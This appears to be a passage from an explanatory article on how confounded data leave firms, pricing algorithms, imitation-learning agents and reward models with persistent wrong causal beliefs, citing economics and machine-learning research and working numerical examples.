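| 34 | 6 | 6 | 70 | 52 |
| 26 | 8 | 8 | 90 | 58 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 110 | 60 |
| −14 | 12 | 12 | 130 | 58 |

Each row is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, where the firm's action is best given its belief, and the firm correctly predicts the average result of that action from its belief. Here the equilibria are all the points on the curve a = α + βb − b².

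Esponda and Pouzo (2014) introduced the concept in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, mainly for firms whose models have the wrong form, such as a monopolist that fits a straight line to a curved demand. Such a firm may have no belief that matches its data exactly, so the definition requires only that its belief be the best fit to the data its own actions produce. They proved that if behaviour settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium.

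Prices can get stuck in the same way. Suppose a shop with no costs sells 100 units a week, minus 10 units for each dollar it charges. Its best price is $5, which earns $250 a week. If it believes it sells 120 units minus 15 per dollar, it charges $4, sells the 60 units it expected and earns $240. If it believes it sells about 67 units minus 5 per dollar, it charges $6.67, sells the 33 units it expected and earns $222.

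### How confounded records could plant the belief

Nothing in this model is confounded. The firm chooses each campaign before that period's noise arises, so the two are unrelated, and a method such as double machine learning would have no bias to remove. The model doesn't explain how the firm came to believe in a slope as wrong as 6, but confounded records are one possible source of that belief.

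Suppose the firm has records of 100 past campaigns, half at x = 5.8 and half at x = 6.2, and that it ran the larger campaigns when demand was weak. At 6.2, sales would normally have averaged 72, but weak demand reduced them to 71.2. At 5.8, strong demand raised them from 68 to 68.8. A line through the two averages has a slope of 2.4/0.4 = 6 and a baseline of 34.

The firm then stops reacting to demand and uses its own estimates to set each campaign, so its new data are free of confounding. It chooses x = 6, which is also its past average, and sells 70 as expected. It can't learn anything about the slope from these new sales, so the error from the old records remains.

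### Why the variation dies out

What the firm learns about the slope depends on how much its campaigns vary. Let V be the sum of the squared differences between past campaigns and their average, and let D be the gap between the next campaign and that average. The standard error of the slope estimate is 1/√V. For a firm with a long record, each campaign changes V and b by approximately

new V = V + D²

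new b = b + (D/new V) × (actual sales − expected sales).

If the firm repeats its average campaign, D is zero and neither figure changes. The firm then attributes any surprise in its sales to the baseline.

In the example, V is 100 × 0.2² = 4, so the standard error of the slope is 0.5. If the same confounded records had centred on x = 8 instead of 6, the fitted line would still have a slope of 6, but it would predict sales of 78 at x = 6. The firm would run that campaign and sell only 70. With D = −2, V would rise to 8 and the slope estimate would rise to 6 + (−2/8) × (−8) = 8. The firm would then choose x = 8, its past average, where it would expect 90 and sell 90. Without noise, retraining would remove half of the error and then stop.

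Noise keeps the firm from repeating the same campaign, but the changes tend to shrink, so the firm may still not learn the slope. Suppose the past average is 6 and the firm tries 6.01. Sales will average about 0.04 more than it expects, far too little to notice against noise of 1. The noise moves the slope estimate by about 0.01/4 = 0.0025. Because the campaign equals the slope estimate, its gap from the past average changes from 0.01 to 0.0125 or 0.0075.

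A rise of 25% followed by a fall of 25% leaves the gap 6% smaller. A smaller gap leads to smaller revisions to the slope, and so to smaller changes in the campaign. If the gap kept shrinking at this rate, all the firm's future campaigns together would raise V only from 4 to about 4.002.

The remaining variation still moves the firm slightly towards the true slope. At a gap of 0.01, the extra 0.04 in sales widens the gap by about 1% per campaign, while noise shrinks it by about 3%. The percentage widening is proportional to the gap, so the two effects roughly balance at a gap of 0.03. A firm that goes further above its average than this will tend to keep increasing its campaigns and correcting its slope.

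A single campaign at x = 7 could therefore overturn the wrong belief. Sales would be about 80, four standard deviations above the 76 the firm expects. Profit would rise from 52 to 55.5, but the firm expects it to fall to 51.5, so it does not run the campaign.

### The result for smooth decision rules

Kaji and colleagues prove that a learner of this kind almost never learns the exact slope, provided that its decision rule meets two conditions:

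- When the firm is nearly certain, its action changes smoothly with its estimates and their precision.
- Its action responds to a change in the slope estimate even if the baseline estimate changes to keep the current forecast the same. For example, a firm that moves from a baseline of 34 and a slope of 6 to a baseline of 28 and a slope of 7 still expects sales of 70 at x = 6, but it now prefers x = 7.

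Under these conditions, the slope estimate converges to a wrong value with probability one, for all but a negligible set of true values. This result holds whether the firm follows a rule of thumb or maximises profit. It also applies to automated bidding systems and AI agents instructed to maximise each period's profit.

The second condition matters because the firm's responses to its estimates allow noise to bring the campaign close to its past average, where learning nearly stops. This is surprising, since a firm that responds more to its estimates would seem to experiment more. A firm that always aims for sales of 70 violates the condition, because it chooses x = 6 under either belief. Kaji and colleagues show that a firm using this type of rule can learn the slope with probability close to one. The firm's adjustments also fade, but slowly enough for V to keep growing.

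A spending cap stops learning altogether if the firm believes that advertising is worth more than the cap allows. The firm then always spends at the cap, and it cannot estimate the slope from sales at that one level. The grocery retailer that held its discount at 10 points had the same problem.

The theorem does not determine how large the error will be. The firm loses (β − b)²/2 in profit per campaign, so a final estimate of 9.9 would cost it 0.005, while an estimate of 6 would cost it 8. A separate theorem shows that a large error can last. If the firm starts close enough to a wrong equilibrium, with precise enough beliefs, it stays nearby with a probability as close to one as desired. The calculation above suggests that the firm may have to start very close to that equilibrium.

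Firms can also develop wrong beliefs through chance alone. Kaji and colleagues simulated 2,000 advertisers that differed only in the random noise in their sales. All began with the correct best guess, 10 for both the baseline and the slope, but held it with little confidence. After 5,000 campaigns, their estimates were very close to the equilibrium curve, and their slope estimates had essentially stopped changing. About 56% overestimated the baseline and credited too little to advertising, while the other 44% did the reverse.

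### Firms that value what they learn

So far, the firm has considered only the profit from its next campaign. A more patient firm would accept lower profit now to learn something useful for later. Economists have studied this trade-off since at least 1974, when Michael Rothschild analysed sellers who do not know how demand responds to their prices. Esponda and Pouzo credit his work and later papers with the insight that people can rationally end up with wrong beliefs if experiments are costly.

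Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, extend their result to firms that experiment optimally. They measure patience by a discount factor δ, so if δ is 0.9, a dollar of profit from the next campaign is worth 90 cents today. For every δ below one, an optimal policy again leaves the firm with a wrong slope, for all but a negligible set of true values. So a policy with a real chance of learning the slope exactly cannot be optimal for such a firm.

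A rough calculation for the advertising example shows why. A test that moves the campaign a distance d from the best-looking one costs d²/2 in expected profit. It also raises V by about d², which increases expected profit in each later campaign by about d²/(2V²). Those later campaigns are together worth δ/(1 − δ) times one campaign today, so a small test pays only while

V < √(δ/(1 − δ)).

The size of the test cancels out, so shrinking a test does not make it worthwhile. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 stops testing when V reaches 3, and one with a factor of 0.99 stops at about 10.

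As δ approaches one, the limit disappears. Kaji and colleagues show that an infinitely patient firm can learn the true slope without reducing its long-run average profit. Researchers often judge learning algorithms by long-run average profit, which ignores when the costs of experimenting occur. An algorithm that meets this standard may still experiment more than a firm that discounts future profit would want.

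Their simulations used a discount factor of 0.6, so each campaign's profit counted for only 60% as much as the one before. Sellers who began with an estimate of 1.5 times the true price effect had a median estimate of 1.57 times the true effect after 1,000 periods, and those who began at half the true effect had a median of 0.66 times. We can infer little about patient firms from these results. By the rough rule for advertising, firms this impatient would stop testing at a V of about 1.2, and all the simulated advertisers began with at least 2.5.

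The optimal policy is also optimal only under the firm's own beliefs. With a slope estimate of 6 and a V of 4, the firm calculates that knowing the exact slope would add 1/(2V), or 0.125, to its profit per campaign, but the true gain would be 8. Confounded records can therefore mislead a firm about both the effect of its advertising and the value of testing it. A firm that suspects confounding should not use this calculation to decide whether a test is worthwhile.

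### Outside data and mandatory randomisation

Kaji and colleagues limit their results to cases where the relation between campaigns and sales is stable and the firm learns only from its own actions. They note that outside data, mandated experiments or naturally occurring variation could change the conclusion. If a budget cut forced the firm in the example to reduce its campaign to x = 3, it would expect sales of 52 but get 40, a gap too large to attribute to noise.

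Outside data could start the correction too. Suppose a trustworthy study of similar firms estimated the slope at 10, with a standard error of 0.5. The firm believes its own estimate is equally precise, so it would average the two and get a slope of 8. It would then raise its campaign from 6 to 8, which is itself a large experiment, and the resulting sales would push its estimate higher.

Mandatory randomisation does not depend on such luck. Suppose company policy requires the firm to flip a coin before each campaign to decide whether to make it 0.2 larger or 0.2 smaller than usual. This costs 0.02 per campaign and adds 0.04 to V each time. After 100 campaigns centred on x = 6, V would have risen from 4 to 8 and the slope estimate from 6 to 8. If the firm discarded the confounded records and used only the randomised ones, its estimate would centre on the true value of 10, with a standard error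 of 0.5.

The policy has to require the variation even when the firm's estimates suggest that it is a waste of money. eBay, for example, switched off advertisements in randomly chosen regions regardless of what its bidding software estimated.

### Sellers whose price experiments coincide

Varying a price at random may still give the wrong answer if rivals vary theirs at the same time. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, study sellers who continually experiment with prices but cannot see all their rivals' prices. Each seller varies its price around a central level for a while, fits a straight line to its sales, and then moves that level towards the price calculated from the line.

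Consider two sellers who each sell

100 − 10 × own price + 4 × rival's price

units a week and have no costs. If one seller raises its price by $1 and the rival does nothing, it loses 10 units. If the rival raises its price by $1 in the same week, it loses only 6, because some of the rival's customers switch to it. A seller who can't see the rival's price will attribute the smaller loss to its own price and conclude that customers are less sensitive than they are.

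This is omitted-variable bias, with the rival's price as the hidden confounder. The size of the bias depends on how much the rival's price changes, on average, when the seller raises its own by $1. The table shows how the bias affects the prices the two sellers eventually reach.

| Rival's average change per $1 increase | Units the seller thinks it loses | Long-run price | Weekly revenue per seller |
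|---|---|---|---|
| −$0.50 | 12 | $5.56 | $370 |
| $0 | 10 | $6.25 | $391 |
| $0.25 | 9 | $6.67 | $400 |
| $1.00 | 6 | $8.33 | $417 |

When the tests are unrelated, both sellers charge $6.25, the Nash equilibrium, where neither could earn more by changing its price alone. When the tests coincide exactly, both charge $8.33, the price they would choose if they colluded to maximise their combined revenue, although they have never communicated.

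More data would bring the price closer to the biased level of $8.33, not back to $6.25. Light and Wang prove that prices converge to the biased level if each seller's own price affects its sales strongly enough compared with its rivals' prices. The average squared distance from that level falls roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of periods, so a hundred times as many periods would make it about a tenth as large.

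Sellers may run their price tests at the same time without meaning to. Amazon limits how often software can request price changes, which encourages sellers to update prices in batches at similar times. Many sellers also use the same repricing services, and events such as Black Friday change many prices at once. Even partial overlap has an effect. For example, two sellers might each use their higher test price 75% of the time when a shared system is in one state and 25% of the time when it is in the other. If the two states are equally common, a $1 increase by one seller comes with an average increase of $0.25 by the other, as in the table's third row. But Light and Wang did not measure how closely real sellers' experiments coincide, so the size of the effect in real markets is unknown.

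The bias can also lower prices. Light and Wang give an example in which small sellers track one major seller but not each other. All the sellers' price tests tend to move together, but once the small sellers adjust for the major seller's price, the remaining changes in their own prices tend to go in opposite directions. The small sellers then overestimate how sensitive their customers are to price and charge less than the Nash price.

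A seller who can see every rival's price can include those prices in the regression, which removes the bias. This fails if all the prices always move together, because the data then have no weeks when one price changed without the others. Independent experiments also remove the bias, even when sellers can't see each other's prices. Sellers can still change prices at the same times if each flips its own coin to decide whether to raise or lower its price.

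Sellers could also coordinate their experiments, provided that they keep their tests separate. For instance, one could hold its price steady while the other ran a test, and then they could swap. Light and Wang cite a 2024 paper by Yang, Lee and Chen in which firms follow a set schedule of price experiments and their prices converge to the Nash equilibrium. But sellers may have little incentive to adopt such a schedule. In the example, each would lose $26 a week by moving from $8.33 to $6.25, while their customers would benefit.

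## AI systems trained on other people's choices

Many AI systems learn from decisions that other people made, whereas the retailers, airlines and advertisers in the earlier cases learned from records of their own. Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, driving software can learn by copying human drivers, and reward models learn which of two answers people prefer. The people making these choices often knew things that the records leave out. If that knowledge affected both what they did and how it turned out, it is a hidden confounder.

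### An expert who knows where the prize is

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the problem using the example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model then learns from records of many such games, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

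The expert wins every recorded game, so the model correctly learns that

P(prize given the expert opens box 1) = 1.

Now the model plays in the expert's place. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, since the expert opened each box half the time. Having picked box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, because opening box 1 always led to a prize in its records. The true probability is

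P(prize given do(open box 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

The two figures differ because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is and the model's choice does not. By Bayes' rule, seeing the expert open box 1 raises the probability that the prize is there from 1/2 to 1. When the model opens box 1, that probability should stay at 1/2. If the model raises it to 1 anyway, it is treating its own action as evidence about the world, a mistake Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

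They describe self-delusion as unrelated to observational confounding. The model does predict the expert perfectly and go wrong only when it acts, but the coupon model from the first example also predicted spending correctly under the shop's usual policy and went wrong only when the policy changed.

### How losing can make a model more confident

A player who gets several turns should be able to recover from a bad guess. To test this, Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert playing five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

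Suppose a model that imitates this expert starts with machine 3 and wins nothing.

| | Probability that machine 3 is the best |
|---|---|
| Before playing | 20% |
| After the loss, if the model treats its choice as evidence | 33% |
| After the loss, if the model treats its choice as an intervention | 8% |

An expert's choice of machine 3 would multiply the odds favouring it over any other machine by six (60% against 10%). A loss divides those odds by three (25% against 75%). If the model counts both, the odds double, so it becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing. If it counts only the loss, it becomes less confident, as it should.

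Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the model treated its choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one, it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines early on and was mostly playing the best one by the end of every run. The advertiser with the wrong slope stopped learning because its campaigns stopped varying. The model that treats its choices as evidence keeps receiving evidence against its choice, but false evidence from its own actions outweighs it.

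### Counterfactual teaching

In a model with explicit probabilities, the correction is simple. The model leaves its own actions out when it updates its beliefs and counts only their results. A neural network trained to predict the next step has no separate term to leave out, so Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching:

1. The model predicts what the expert would do next, then chooses its own action.
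2. The expert, who knows the hidden state, reveals what they would have done at that point. Training moves the model's prediction towards that answer.
3. The game continues from the action the model chose, not the expert's.

The model therefore trains on histories that contain its own uninformed choices, and learns that those choices reveal nothing about the hidden state.

This method needs an expert who can answer questions during training, and old recordings can't take the expert's place. If the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A recording that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was somewhere else in that game and the expert knew it. Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem would remain even if the data contained every possible sequence of events. They left training from recordings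 alone as an open problem.

Self-delusion disappears if the model can observe everything relevant that the expert knew. It is also negligible when the model's observations soon reveal the hidden state. For example, a detailed request to a chatbot leaves less doubt about what the user wants than a vague one does.

### Retraining on the results of the model's own actions

Retraining can reduce or worsen self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text ends up on the web and then in its training data, retraining will only confirm its delusions. But *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that retraining can remove them if the new data include the real results of the model's actions.

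One test used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five changed between games. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so they always opened the lock. A model trained on these games could learn the ten fixed settings but had to guess the other five, and it still tended to predict success.

Douglas and colleagues then let the model play, labelled its failures, and retrained it on those games. A measure of the gap between the model's predicted and true chances of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of games it solved barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining taught the model that its guesses often fail, but could not teach it the code, which changed every game.

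The hidden factor can also be the skill of the person acting. In another of their examples, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. The best plan is to choose three diamonds, which always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. But among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, because most of them choose a heart later.

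A model trained on random players and asked to play like a winner therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, although it would always follow that diamond with two more. Retraining the model on its own winning games fixes this. Each round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal strategy if the original players had some chance of taking every action. In their experiments with noughts and crosses, two rounds of retraining raised the first-moving model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

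### Language models and their own mistakes

Ortega and colleagues illustrate self-delusion with an imaginary chatbot that keeps returning to a false claim about a restaurant's menu after a customer corrects it. Researchers have found related behaviour in experiments on real language models, although they were not testing for self-delusion.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The researchers replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Making the models larger did not prevent this. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history but also got worse as errors increased.

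Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue a history full of errors with more errors. This resembles self-delusion, since errors in a person's text are evidence of a careless writer, and the model may treat its own errors as the same kind of evidence.

Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. The accuracy of the "thinking" versions of Qwen3 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their developers had trained them with rewards for success, not only to continue text. Another is that the models did not look back at their earlier answers, which would avoid the false evidence without teaching them to interpret it correctly. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason first.

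A model can recognise an error and still perform worse because of it. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models read a wrong draft solution to a number puzzle and correctly judged it to be wrong. Some then partly recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did without the draft. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models miss errors in their own output that they correct when the same errors appear to come from someone else. On one set of maths problems, models used about 180% more words that signal a correction when the errors were attributed to others. The paper suggests that these models were trained on few examples of writers correcting themselves. This is a simpler explanation than models treating their own text as the work of an informed writer, although that would produce the same behaviour.

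### A brake light that seems to cause braking

Things other than hidden knowledge can also confound a model that copies people. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how giving such a model more information can make it perform worse.

Suppose a model learns to drive from recordings that show the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A driver braking for a pedestrian will usually still be braking a moment later, so the light predicts the driver's next action very well. The pedestrian caused both the light and the continued braking, but the model can learn to brake only when the light is on. When it drives by itself, the light stays off because it hasn't braked, so it doesn't brake for pedestrians. A model trained with the dashboard hidden has to learn from the road, and it drives well.

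De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier experiment by other researchers, who trained models to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Some models were given the car's recent path, which reveals the driver's previous actions.

| | With recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-back driving data | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions needed | 2.94 | 1.30 |
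| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The models given the path as input predicted the driving data better but had nearly twice as many collisions, so a test on held-back records would have ranked the wrong model higher.

To correct the error, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act on any combination of its inputs by hiding a random selection at each training step. They then ran the network with different inputs hidden and used the scores to work out which inputs it should rely on. The network would drive better with the brake light hidden, which would show that the light does not matter. In two simple control tasks, this method found the right inputs within tens of runs.

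The researchers also tried asking an expert what to do in situations where the versions disagreed. That worked in the control tasks but not in Atari games. Both methods work best when each input describes one thing. Performance fell when the researchers scrambled the inputs so that each mixed relevant and irrelevant information.

Later researchers have looked for corrections that are easier to apply. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the system's starting position to find misleading inputs, without asking an expert or using a score. It worked on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a robot arm. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked while performing a task, and trains the model to attend to the same places. It also improved an earlier method that hides whole objects at random. Chosen starting positions and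 eye movements both add information that the original recordings lacked. *GABRIL* still describes causal confusion as a common problem.

### Reward models and the people who rate answers

Developers also use people's choices to set the training objective for a language model. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choice. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes research on three robot tasks in which reward models failed to capture what people valued, even after training on many comparisons.

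In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) identify a confounder in how developers collect these comparisons. The person who writes a prompt often also judges the answers, so their aims affect both which answers appear and which one they choose. Their example is medical experts, who ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon, and tend to prefer such answers.

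Some constructed numbers show how large the error could be. Suppose one user in five is an expert. Experts prefer a technical answer to a plain one 80% of the time, and other users do so 30% of the time. Among all users, the technical answer should win

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%

of comparisons. But if experts write 90% of the prompts that lead to such a comparison, it wins

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%

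of those on record. A reward model can see the prompt, so it might learn to favour technical answers only for technical questions. That would still fail a patient who asks a technical question and wants a plain answer.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the problem on a public data set with two kinds of comparison. In one, people asked for help and judged which answer was more helpful. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and judged which was less harmful. Other researchers had added artificial labels for how each pair of answers would be judged under the opposite aim. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often the prompt matched the judge's aim, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data. Each reward model trained on 30,000 comparisons and received the judge's aim as an input.

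The table shows how often two of the models predicted the preferred answer. Guessing would score 50%. The adjusted model had extra training to stop it from using the type of prompt as a clue to the judge's aim.

| Prompts that match the judge's aim in training | Basic model, matching pairs | Adjusted model, matching pairs | Basic model, mismatched pairs | Adjusted model, mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
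| 50% | 60.9% | 66.3% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 67.6% | 58.4% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 68.4% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

With fully confounded data, both models did little better than guessing on mismatched pairs, and the adjustment didn't help. But when 10% of the training pairs were mismatched, the adjusted model's accuracy on such pairs rose by 5.4 points, more than half the gain from removing the confounding completely.

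The correction would be harder to make in a real service, because the researchers simulated the confounding and told the models each judge's aim, which a company usually doesn't know.

Reward models can also fail because good qualities tend to occur together. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ranked answers by a score weighted one-quarter on truthfulness and three-quarters on following instructions. As they raised the correlation between the two qualities from 0 to 0.9, the model's accuracy on data similar to its training data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

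Only pairs of this second kind show how people weigh one quality against the other. If the differences between answers follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π,

which is 50% when ρ is 0, about 30% when it is 0.6 and 14% when it is 0.9. In the full data set that the researchers used, the correlation was 0.63.

They recommend changing how developers collect data instead of relying on better model designs:

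- Assign prompts at random to a representative group of people, so that the judge's aims are unrelated to the prompt.
- Ask people to explain their choices, or use background information about them to infer their aims.
- Generate pairs of answers that differ in only one quality, such as length, and concentrate on the comparisons about which the model is least certain.

### Whether scale removes causal errors

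Researchers disagree about whether larger models and more data will remove such errors. Those who doubt it point out that different causes can produce identical records, as they did in the two coupon shops. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) states this as a general result. Data from more places or periods may not help if a hidden factor varies between them. A model trained on both years of the coupon shop's records, with the years unlabeled, would predict an average that is wrong for each year, and adding a third year would not show that the coupon does nothing.

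*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) applies this argument to language models, which learn from text without acting. The paper favours world models, which predict what happens next from the current state and a chosen action, but acknowledges that they can also learn false causes if trained only on passive records. The promotion model is an example, since it took the discount as an input and still got the discount's effect wrong.

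*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) proves that language models' failure to recover causal structure from statistics comes from how they learn, not from a lack of data or size. It proposes asking a language model simple questions, such as whether setting one variable would change another, and having a separate program work out the causal structure from the answers. This still depends on the language model answering correctly.

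The argument for scale is that large and varied data often contain clues to the hidden factor. A model given the coupon shop's emails as well as its sales records might find a message telling staff to send coupons to regular customers. The confounder would then no longer be hidden, which is one of the conditions under which Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to vanish. Text also includes reports of experiments. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that experimental results are still experimental for someone who only reads about them.

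Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model trained to copy an expert could learn to experiment. In each game, the expert faced a new system of five linked variables, changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. Variable D never affected variable E in the training games but strongly affected it in the test games, and the model had to discover this from its own experiments. It came close to the best possible score, and its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, including two based on correlations.

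Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, could do something similar. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward, after reading four worked examples that covered only two of these features. It succeeded on the third feature only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

Explanations also helped with completely confounded data. In one experiment, the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. Models that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and those that learned explanations about texture chose by texture. The models would presumably have followed wrong explanations just as readily. A language model trained on a retailer's old reports that credit promotions with larger baskets would learn the same false effect as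 it would from the sales data.

Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that passive learning removes confounding. Their models could run experiments when tested, and the systems they studied had few variables and no feedback loops. The researchers also expect models with interactive training to do better. Their results mostly address a different question from the one the sceptics raise. A language model can learn from books that a retailer should randomise its discounts, but however much it reads, it cannot calculate the true 20 cents per point from the confounded sales records alone.

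### Recent tests of causal learning

Adding experimental results to the training data may not be enough for a model to learn the direction of an effect. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) trained language models on artificial worlds in which two variables were negatively correlated although one had a positive effect on the other. At six increasing shares of data from interventions, from zero to 100%, the models' accuracy on the direction of the effect was 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If such data were sufficient for these models, accuracy should have risen towards 1.

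Models that can choose their own experiments have done better. Richards, Gopnik and Precup (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, asked people and language models to find out which objects activate a machine. The machine needed only one object in some versions and several at once in others. Some leading models came close to human accuracy but often needed more tests. The task was harder for both people and models when the machine needed several objects.

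An experiment run entirely inside a language model can still be confounded. Some researchers ask a model to simulate a user, change one detail, and compare its responses. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) shows that changing the detail can also change the simulated user's hidden traits. In the coupon example, a model trained on the shop's records would usually simulate a shopper with a coupon as a frequent visitor. Average simulated spending would be $54 with a coupon and $36 without one, even if the researcher chose which version to run by coin toss. Specifying how often the shopper visits would remove this false $18 difference, but only a researcher who already suspected that confounder would think to specify it.
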